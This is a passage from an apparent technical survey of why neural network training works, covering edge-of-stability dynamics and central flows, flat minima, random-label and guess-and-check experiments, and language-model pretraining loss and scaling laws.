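*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes one training run of a vision transformer, a transformer adapted to images, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then swung more widely along the sharpest direction, and the loss rose. Next, the sharpness fell quickly below 200, the swings shrank and the loss came back down. This cycle repeated until about step 3,600, when a second eigenvalue also reached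 200 and the parameters began swinging in two directions at once.

The sudden fall in sharpness comes from a term that the quadratic approximation leaves out. Damian, Nichani and Lee identified it in 2023 by expanding the loss to third order. Suppose the parameters are displaced by a distance x from a central point w along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S(w).

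The first term is the gradient at the central point. The second produces the swings, and since x changes sign at every step, its effects largely cancel. The third contains ∇S, the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. This term depends on x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so its effects do not cancel. Each step against the gradient therefore also lowers the sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the swing.

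A loss with two parameters is enough to show this self-stabilisation:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − ½y.

Here y is both the position along the valley and the curvature across it. The term −½y pushes y up, which narrows the valley. The slope with respect to y is ½x² − ½, so y rises when x is between −1 and 1 and falls when x swings outside that range.

With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If gradient descent starts at x = 2, y = 21, x changes sign at each of the first five steps and reaches −2.69, while y falls to 19.85. The next step brings x to 2.65, so the swings have started to shrink. They keep shrinking while y is below 20, and once they are small enough, y rises again.

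In the lecture *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) concludes that gradient descent converges because it keeps the curvature small, not because the curvature was small to begin with. The argument above uses nothing specific to neural networks, and Cohen expects self-stabilisation in other problems too. On this view, the steady rise in sharpness that brings training to the threshold distinguishes deep learning from other problems.

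### The averaged path

The individual swings are hard to predict, and with several eigenvalues at the threshold they are often chaotic. In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues predict the average path instead. The average of x is zero, so the second term in the expansion above drops out. The average of x² is a positive number σ², so the third term stays. This gives a smooth path called the central flow:

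dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

Below the threshold there are no lasting swings, so σ² is zero and the path is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, the researchers set σ² to the only value that keeps the sharpness from rising further. In the two-parameter example that value is 1, because swings of size 1 push y down as hard as the term −½y pushes it up.

Equivalently, the central flow follows the gradient without the part that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of training and a limit on sharpness, which can change the route. The loss along the central flow never rises, so an uneven loss curve can hide steady progress. The actual loss is higher on average, by σ²/η when the parameters oscillate along one direction, because they spend their time on the valley's sides instead of its floor.

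Experiments on six architectures, three for images and three for sequences, tested the prediction by running gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting parameters. The two generally stayed close, while the ordinary gradient flow drifted away from gradient descent once training reached the threshold. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. These results are unusually strong evidence for a theory of training because they concern the actual parameters of real networks, though all the networks were small.

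The derivation is informal, and its predictions are less accurate at very high learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks. The flow takes a lot of computation to calculate. The original version covered gradient descent and RMSProp (Adam without momentum), both using the full dataset at each step. It also assumed that sharpness rises, and did not predict how limiting the sharpness affects what the network learns.

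*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) studies losses with a steep valley and a weak force of relative strength ε along its floor. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate: the parameters jump across the valley at every step, cycles of self-stabilisation take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, a cycle takes about 100 steps and movement along the valley about 10,000. In this limit, gradient descent follows the central flow. Berthier presents the result as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence and notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

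*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for momentum and Adam. Rod flow treats two successive parameter settings as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and length. It averages over only the jumps from side to side, while the central flow also averages over the slower cycles of self-stabilisation. In a small network trained with AdamW, both flows stayed closer to the real path than a model that leaves out the swings.

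### What changes with small batches

Large networks almost always train on random batches, which make the parameters jitter even where the loss is nearly flat, so jitter alone does not show that training has reached a stability limit. If the sharpness levels off, it usually does so below 2/η, and at lower values for smaller batches.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, does settle at 2/η. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight given to larger gradients. To check that it marks a real limit, they changed the settings partway through training. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch only increased the jitter. Afterwards, the same changes made the loss spike. *Momentum Further Constrains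 Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports a similar regime, also dependent on batch size, for SGD with momentum.

In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) explain why the ordinary sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For training to remain at the edge, the average of x² has to stay constant, where x is the displacement along the sharpest direction. Without noise, this happens when each step multiplies x by −1, which requires a sharpness of exactly 2/η. Batch noise adds a little to x² at every step, so the multiplier has to be slightly smaller in size, which requires a lower sharpness. They predict that the gap between the sharpness and 2/η is proportional to the variance of the noise along the sharpest direction, and so inversely proportional to the batch size.

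They trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200:

| Network | Batch of 50 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 190.8 | 207.8 |
| Convolutional | 131 | 202 |

In the fully connected network, the gap shrank somewhat faster than predicted as batches grew, scaling as the batch size to the power −1.27 rather than −1. The derivation assumes that the curvature and its rate of change stay constant while training is at the edge. The measurements support the mechanism, but the formula's absolute predictions are less reliable because they depend heavily on how the rate of sharpening is measured.

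*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model of deep linear networks in which the noise in SGD can favour either flat or sharp solutions. Unequal amounts of noise in different labels push SGD towards sharp ones, and experiments on realistic datasets showed the same effect. The model covers only the leading effect of the learning rate, so it does not reproduce the edge of stability.

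### Whether flat solutions generalise better

High learning rates and small batches limit sharpness, which might also explain why networks do well on new data. The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes a 2017 finding that large batches lead to sharper minima and worse performance on new data. Andreyev and Beneventano cite many studies in which smaller batches improved generalisation, and others in which training methods designed to find flat minima performed well.

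There are also reasons to expect a connection between flatness and generalization. If small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, the parameters can be stored with less precision, and the bounds discussed earlier give a better guarantee for networks that compress well. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares flatness to a wide margin. When a class boundary passes close to training examples, a small change in the parameters can move it across them and raise the loss, so a flat minimum suggests that the boundary is far from the training examples.

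The main objection is that sharpness depends on the parameters, whereas performance on new data depends only on the function they produce. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that any such ReLU network has arbitrarily sharper versions that compute the same function. In the one-neuron network, for example, multiplying a by 30 and dividing b by 30 leaves the function unchanged but raises the sharpness of the fit at a = 1, b = 1.5 from 13 to about 3,600. All these versions make the same predictions, so their sharpness cannot explain how well they predict.

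This refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly. Sharpness and generalisation could still be connected among the minima that training finds, since nothing in ordinary training favours such lopsided weights. One could also look for a measure of flatness that rescaling does not change. But there is not yet a general theoretical guarantee based on flatness. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), bounds based on stability at a minimum exist only for a few settings, such as two-layer ReLU networks, and still change when the weights are rescaled.

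Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases among two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to find ones that generalise well. In the third, some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but the algorithms still find good ones, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

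More recent work also counts against a general rule that flat minima generalise better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that networks trained with regularisation, meaning extra measures against overfitting, often end at sharper minima and can still generalise better. On synthetic tasks, both flat and sharp solutions could generalise perfectly, depending on the shape of the boundary the task required. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that flat minima may not generalise well when training data are scarce. It also separates the claim that flat minima generalise from the claim that training favours them because they occupy more of parameter space, which the next section discusses.

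How reliably flatness indicates good generalisation depends on which networks are compared. When researchers vary the batch size for one architecture and dataset, flatter solutions often perform better, but batch size also changes things other than sharpness. The edge-of-stability experiments do not settle how flatness relates to generalisation, because they measured how training proceeds. Cohen and colleagues (2021) explicitly made no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

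### Low-loss paths between solutions

A curved path joins two perfect fits of the one-neuron network, and along it ab stays at 1.5 and the loss stays at zero, although the loss rises along the straight line between them. These two fits are therefore not in separate valleys with high ground between them, which is where the picture of a ball in a valley suggests different training runs end.

In larger networks, paths of low loss often connect solutions reached from different starting parameters. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random parameters and searched for curved paths between them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both training and test loss stayed almost as low along the paths they found as at the ends. This suggests that the solutions lie in one connected region rather than in separate valleys.

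Such paths do not always exist. Without its ReLU, the one-neuron network also fits the example at a = −1, b = −1.5. Every path from that solution to a = 1, b = 1.5 must pass through a point where a or b is zero, which makes the output 0 and the loss 4.5. Adding a second neuron removes this barrier, because it can gradually take over the output while the first neuron's weights shrink to zero, change sign and grow again, with the total output unchanged throughout. Extra neurons can connect solutions that would be separate in a smaller network.

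## Experiments that scramble the labels or replace gradient descent

The same network trained in the same way on the same images can do well on new images or no better than guessing, depending on the labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes and kept these labels fixed throughout training. A network can memorise such labels, but they contain nothing that would help it classify other images.

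Their main network was a small version of Inception, a convolutional design, with 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 images. They trained it by SGD with momentum, using the same learning rate and other settings for the random labels as for the true ones.

| Training labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | No | 100% | 85.75% |
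| Random | No | 100% | 9.78% |

Regularisation here means cropping the images at random during training and pulling the weights slightly towards zero. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

Random labels lengthened training by only a small factor. The loss took a while to start falling, then fell quickly. The network could even fit images of random noise, and the loss started falling sooner than for photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, although nobody had tuned the settings for that task.

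Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, towards the 90 per cent expected from guessing. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels and still learn part of the pattern in the correct ones.

### What random labels rule out

With the same architecture, optimiser and images, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points for true labels and 90 for random labels. Those three factors alone therefore cannot explain the smaller gap. This is why the capacity bounds discussed earlier fail for such networks.

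The same argument rules out a guarantee based on uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one training example changes, in the worst case over all datasets. Because it covers all datasets, a training method has the same value for true labels as for random ones. If that value were small enough to guarantee a small gap between training and test error, the gap would also have been small for random labels, but it was large.

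Regularisation is not the main explanation either, since removing it lowered test accuracy by only 3.3 points on CIFAR-10. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but that is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the reason training loss is easy to reduce must differ from the reason networks generalise, because training stayed easy when scrambled labels left nothing to generalise.

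The experiments with random labels do not rule out explanations that involve the labels. For example, training might favour simple functions, and true labels might allow a simple fit where random labels do not. But the size of the weights is not a reliable measure of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which trains a linear model on fixed features, using the shortest weight vector that fits. Applying a wavelet transform, a standard filter, to the images first halved the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, even though it increased the length of the weight vector from about 220 to 390.

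### Double descent and bad perfect fits

As models grow, their test error often rises to a peak near the size at which they can only just fit the training set. Beyond that size it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern double descent. The second fall conflicts with the expectation from classical statistics that a model with enough parameters to fit the noise in its data will do badly on new data.

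Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose we fit a linear model to 100 examples, each with p independent Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance 1, choosing the shortest weight vector whenever many fit perfectly. The noise adds p/(99 − p) to the expected squared error on new data if p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) if p is above 101. That is about 1 for 50 inputs, 10 for 90, 11 for 110 and 0.11 for 1,000. Near p = 100 there is hardly any choice of fit, and the weights must become very large to match every error in the labels. With 1,000 inputs, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the shortest one spreads the noise over many small weights. The shortest fit can also lose part of the true pattern, so the largest model is not always the best.

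The second fall in error depends on which perfect fit training selects, because large networks always have perfect fits that do badly on test data. An engineer could steer SGD to one of these by adding the test images to the training set with wrong labels. A network that can memorise random labels can learn these too, and it would classify all the original training images correctly and all the test images wrongly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues report in their talk slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that a small image network with just over 10,000 parameters can reach perfect training accuracy while misclassifying 10,000 test images.

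### The volume hypothesis

Gradient descent may avoid these bad fits because it is biased towards good ones, or because good ones are more common. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. If so, even guess and check should generalise well. This method redraws all the parameters at random until the network fits every training example.

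Drawing parameters at random makes some functions much more likely than others. Suppose a and b in the one-neuron network a·ReLU(b·x) are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Half of all draws have a negative b, and for these the network outputs 0 for every positive input. The other half are spread over infinitely many lines. Larger networks have more redundancy of this kind. If a neuron has no effect on the output, its incoming weights can take any value, so a function that needs few neurons can occupy a large volume of parameter space.

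In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) review evidence that when a network's weights are drawn at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially with the length of that function's shortest description. Some ways of drawing the weights weaken this bias towards simple functions, and networks then generalise less well.

The argument behind the countable-hypothesis bound shows how the bias could help, if each function's prior is its probability of being drawn at random. Suppose the correct function has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of being drawn. With 700 training examples, the probability that guess and check ends with a function that is wrong on at least 10 per cent of inputs is then at most 0.9⁷⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, however many parameters the network has. But guess and check might need around 10³⁰ draws to find a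 fit, so it could generalise well and still be too slow to use.

Pakman and colleagues object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a fit generalises depends on the data it is later applied to, so no network has a large volume of good solutions independently of the data. Random labels are an extreme case, because a typical perfect fit to them does no better than guessing. They consider the bias towards simple functions more basic, and think it leads to a large volume of good fits when the task is simple enough.

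### SGD as an approximate random sampler

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the functions that SGD finds with those that random sampling would find. On two-class tasks, they identified each function by the labels it gave to a set of test examples. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopped each one after the first pass that ended with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

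Drawing random parameters until they fit the training data would have taken too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the probability of each function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model equivalent to a randomly drawn network with infinitely wide layers. These estimates agreed closely with how often SGD found each function, for several architectures and on images, film reviews and other data. The estimated probabilities of functions that fit the training data perfectly varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the small fraction with the highest probability, which also had low test error. Adam and other variants of SGD gave similar results.

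Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and that the choice of optimiser has a second-order effect. The agreement is good evidence that random networks and SGD favour many of the same functions, but it relies on an infinite-width approximation, which may not describe practical networks. Two distributions can also agree well over hundreds of orders of magnitude and still differ by several percentage points in test accuracy.

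### Guess and check with a few images

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes training a standard image network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that do not use the gradient. All of them generalised far better than a linear model, so good performance does not depend on the details of one optimiser. However, none of these methods samples at random from the networks that fit the training data perfectly, so the results do not show how well a typical one generalises.

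Chiang and colleagues used guess and check instead of gradient descent. They drew every parameter of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept the networks that correctly classified every image in a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes. In the abstract of *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, they report test accuracy comparable to SGD's, which they took as support for the volume hypothesis.

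Multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a constant can lower the loss on correctly classified images without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights before computing the loss, as their slides explain. They then compared networks with similar losses. They acknowledge that without this matching, SGD would do "much much better", because most of the networks found by guess and check have higher losses. Matching the losses tests whether SGD has an advantage beyond reaching a low loss, but it leaves out any benefit from SGD's ability to reach that loss.

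Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that its result depends on the scale of the starting weights. With 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, and starting weights between −1 and 1 as in the earlier experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess and check 82.8 per cent. With a standard, smaller scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. The change made no difference to guess and check, because rescaling the weights changes the size of a ReLU network's outputs but not which class scores highest.

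The large starting weights had made SGD stop too early. They produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients are then tiny, and training hardly moves the class boundary away from those images. Both kinds of SGD run fit the training data perfectly, so this is another case where the starting scale alone can lead SGD to a worse perfect fit.

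Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks they had found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So SGD reaches better networks than typical perfect fits, which counts against the strong claim that it only samples from the networks that fit the training data perfectly.

The same results also show that the architecture matters. A typical random fit to only 16 examples classified 82.8 per cent of test images correctly, when guessing would give about 50 per cent. Properly initialized SGD made nearly four fifths fewer errors than the random fit. These proportions apply to an easy two-class task with very little data, and guess and check cannot handle much more. A random labelling of 32 images with two classes has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being correct. Random networks can beat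 those odds, but the number that must be tried still grows exponentially with the number of images.

### Counting networks instead of guessing

Methods from physics can estimate how common good fits are without drawing random parameter settings until one fits well. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic states that share some large-scale property. For a network, the states are parameter settings, and the property can be a particular combination of training loss and test accuracy.

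*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied this idea to a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, the most common test accuracies were very high and rose with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks and found that the most common networks with low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD. This favours the volume hypothesis even more than the guess-and-check results did, since it suggests that SGD can do worse than choosing at random among networks with low training loss. But the advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded in one that was 1,000 neurons wide.

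Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why these results conflict with Peleg and Hein's. They suspected that the amount of training data was the cause, and tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so the smallest architecture, with 75,958 weights, has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q.

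They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings while keeping a running estimate of g:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically between three and nine) and compute the new training and test accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
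4. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

Suppose one pair of accuracies has 1,000 times as many settings as another. The walk always accepts a move from the common pair to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only about once in 1,000 attempts. This cancels the difference in numbers, so the walk spends about the same time at both. The estimates become finer as f approaches 1. To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only settings with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies. They divided this range among several walks, which exchanged settings where their ranges overlapped.

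Among settings with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy falls off steeply on either side of the peak. A setting drawn at random from this group would therefore almost always have a test accuracy close to the peak. The table compares the peak accuracy with the accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set, for the smallest architecture on MNIST.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
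|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally diminishes as the training set grows, and that the architecture then matters more. The gap in accuracy does shrink, but both methods are approaching 100 per cent, which leaves less room for a gap. The ratio of error rates shows gradient descent's advantage growing on MNIST, where random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio was also higher at 600 images than at 30 for their two other architectures on MNIST. It fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The data therefore support a shrinking gap in percentage points more clearly than a general decline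 in what gradient descent contributes.

The gap did not always shrink steadily. Three architectures, two datasets and two kinds of gradient training (full-batch and small-batch) give twelve series of gaps. All twelve gaps were smaller at 300 images than at 30, but four grew again between 300 and 600, three of them with the deeper architecture. The largest increase was from 8.3 to 12.6 points, and the results of gradient training varied by several points between runs, so these reversals may be noise. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead in all twelve comparisons, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

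On MNIST, full-batch training had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in all nine comparisons. So in these experiments the advantage over random sampling did not come from the randomness of the batches.

Data size also does not fully reconcile the earlier studies. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using large samples, but the MNIST experiment in that work used 250 training images, which is within the range Pakman and colleagues tested. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent performed much better. Their networks had at least 75,958 parameters, compared with 362 in Yang and colleagues' MNIST network. Network size may therefore explain part of the conflict, especially since Yang and colleagues saw their effect fade in a wide network. Binary weights may explain another part. Gradient descent cannot make small changes to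 a weight that is either +1 or −1, so the training method stores an adjustable real number for each weight. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from typical ones and that they did not aim to model large-scale training directly.

### How width and depth affect random fits

The studies disagree about what happens to randomly sampled perfect fits when networks get larger:

| Setting | Test performance in wider networks | Test performance in deeper networks |
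|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 images (Peleg and Hein) | About the same | Worse |
| 30 to 600 images, binary weights (Pakman and colleagues) | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |
| Spiral data (*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*) | Not compared | Better |
| Matrix factorisation (theorem) | Worse | Better |

Peleg and Hein found that SGD's solutions improved with width. Random sampling ("guess and check") found perfect fits equally often at every width, and these fits did not improve with width, so they attribute the improvement to SGD's own bias. Greater depth made the random fits worse and made SGD's solutions worse or left them unchanged, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

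Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check also improves with width. They compared networks with similar losses, and Peleg and Hein showed that the result depends on how the weights are rescaled. At a given loss, wider random networks did better under the original rescaling but worse under one based on how steeply the output changes with the input. The average test accuracy of all the perfect fits needs no rescaling, so it is the safer measure.

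In matrix factorisation, the theorem implies that guess and check does worse than gradient descent in some cases. The task is again to fill in the blanks of a table by writing it as a product of matrices. If the product has two random factors with a large inner dimension, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and the entries are nearly independent. Fitting the known entries then gives almost no information about the blanks. If the product has many random factors, each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, so the product approaches rank 1 and the known entries largely determine the rest. This helps if the true table has low rank. Gradient descent from a small start can find low-rank tables even with only two factors, as the solvable models showed.

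More general networks also have a positive guarantee. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights lie within fixed limits, and draw a setting uniformly at random from those that fit the training data to a chosen precision. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can compute the true rule closely enough. With n training examples, the probability that the random network misses the right output on a new input by more than the chosen precision is then at most of order

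w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out logarithms and some constants. For w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 10, the product is 10,000, while the large network has more than 90,000 parameters.

The proof builds many copies of the small network inside the large one. Each copy leaves some weights free, and the others can vary slightly without changing the function much. With enough examples, the copies together take up more of parameter space than the bad settings that happen to fit. Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required weights from a finite list of values, because an exact copy has no volume when weights can vary continuously.

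Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt m of the labels by a limited amount. The random network must fit these labels too, but its error on new data is still at most of order W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is corrupt, they obtain a bound of roughly W·ε for suitable depths and enough data. This bound is about 1 for a width of 100 and 1 per cent corruption, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is much smaller than 1/W. The theorem does not show that a small network can compute the rule behind photographs or text. It shows that generalisation does not always need a selective optimiser, though gradient descent may still help in practice.

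### Separating the architecture from the optimiser

Random-label tests can be run at full scale, but they cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser, because both stay the same. Changing the architecture while keeping the optimiser gives more direct evidence of the architecture's effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, Inception and a fully connected network with three hidden layers and slightly more parameters both fitted the true training labels perfectly. Without regularisation, Inception's test accuracy was 85.75 per cent and the fully connected network's was 52.39 per cent. The architecture therefore has a large effect on which perfect fit SGD reaches with 50,000 images. The comparison does not show how a typical random fit of either network would perform.

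Guess and check measures that directly, but only for a few images. Counting methods work for hundreds of images but are slow, and the longest runs with 600 images took 645 hours. The Gaussian-process estimates avoid these long runs by assuming very wide layers, and the theorems cover large networks by assuming something about the true rule.

The evidence supports a contribution from both the architecture and gradient descent, but their shares are not fixed. With 16 images, SGD's advantage over random sampling was less than 1 percentage point from one starting scale and 13.5 points from another, with the same architecture and data. The bias of gradient descent also depends on the architecture, which determines how each change in the parameters alters the function. Architectures make some good fits common, and well-tuned gradient descent usually finds better ones than a random draw would, at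 least in the small image tasks where researchers have compared them at ordinary network widths.

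## What the training of large language models shows

Large language models are far too big for comparisons with random sampling, but engineers measure the loss throughout every large training run and have found regularities that no theorem predicted. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the network learns to produce outputs that receive higher rewards.

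### Next-token loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the network gives each word after "I" a probability, given the words before it, of 0.1 for "really", 0.5 for "like" and 0.2 for "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, 1.54, is the loss. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.6. This means the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

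This loss cannot reach zero on new text, because most passages have several possible continuations. Suppose "chocolate" follows "I really like" 60 per cent of the time and "music" follows it 40 per cent of the time. A network that gives the two words those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A network that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. In general, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the next token given the preceding text. To get close to this minimum, a network has to use whatever in the earlier text makes the continuation more predictable, such as the grammar, the topic or the steps of a calculation.

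### Training on each text once

If pretraining uses each text only once, every batch also measures performance on new data. Let ℓ(θ; x) be the loss on a text x. If x is a fresh draw from the source, and so independent of the current parameters, then under mild conditions

E[∇ℓ(θ; x)] = ∇E[ℓ(θ; x)],

where E is the average over all the texts the source could supply. The left side is the average gradient from a fresh text, and the right side is the gradient of the expected loss on new text. Each batch therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the slope that matters. The loss on the batch, measured before the step that uses it, is an equally fair test result.

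Repeated text is not independent of the parameters, because earlier training on it has already changed them. Suppose a source produces the tokens A and B equally often, and the dataset is a single A. Training on it repeatedly pushes the probability of A towards 1. When that probability reaches 0.99, the training loss is 0.01, but the expected loss on a new token is 2.31, compared with 0.69 if each token were given probability one half. Fresh tokens would have included both As and Bs, which would have raised and lowered the probability of A and kept it near one half.

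Memorising random labels also depends on repetition. If every image in that experiment had been new, with a new random label from ten classes, nothing learned from one image would have helped predict the next label, so the average loss before each step could not have fallen below ln 10, about 2.3. The puzzle about fitting noise therefore mostly does not arise in single-pass training. It is still unclear why the expected loss gets so low, since the descent lemma guarantees only a small gradient.

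Pretraining is now only approximately single-pass, because web text contains duplicates and engineers often repeat the text they consider best. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same data lowered the loss almost as much as new text would have, and that further passes helped less and less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025) fixed the amount of text and increased the computation. More passes and more parameters eventually made the loss on new text worse, though pulling the weights towards zero about 30 times as strongly as usual helped considerably. The single-pass argument is therefore a good approximation for a few repetitions, but with many, the gap between training and test loss becomes a practical problem again.

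### Scaling laws

Over a wide range of sizes, the loss on new text follows a simple formula,

L(N, D) = C + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. C estimates the part of the loss that no amount of scale would remove. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind obtained

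L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, so the loss is about 1.94. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model with 280 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens would take about the same amount, but the formula gives it a loss of 1.98. Language models of the time were often closer to the second design, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were too large for their data. Because the exponents are small, reducing the loss further takes large increases in scale. Halving the data term, for example, takes about 12 times as many tokens.

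The fitted laws are most useful for choosing between such designs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes how to use them to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data, or to estimate how much of each a target loss requires. Engineers fit them on small runs before paying for a large one.

The constants in the scaling law are much less certain than its general shape. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024, they got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. A fit also applies only to one training recipe, and better recipes lower the whole curve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

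Why the loss follows a power law is only partly understood. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a leading hypothesis, that the exponents reflect statistical patterns in the data and not just the learning algorithm. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this idea into a numerical prediction for the case where data are the only bottleneck. Their argument has three steps:

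1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a dataset of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of size about P^(−1/2). Training can therefore make use of context only up to the distance where the two are equal, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).
2. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token more predictable. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its final minimum by about n^(−γ).
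3. Putting the usable distance into the second formula gives a loss that approaches its minimum as P^(−γ/(2β)).

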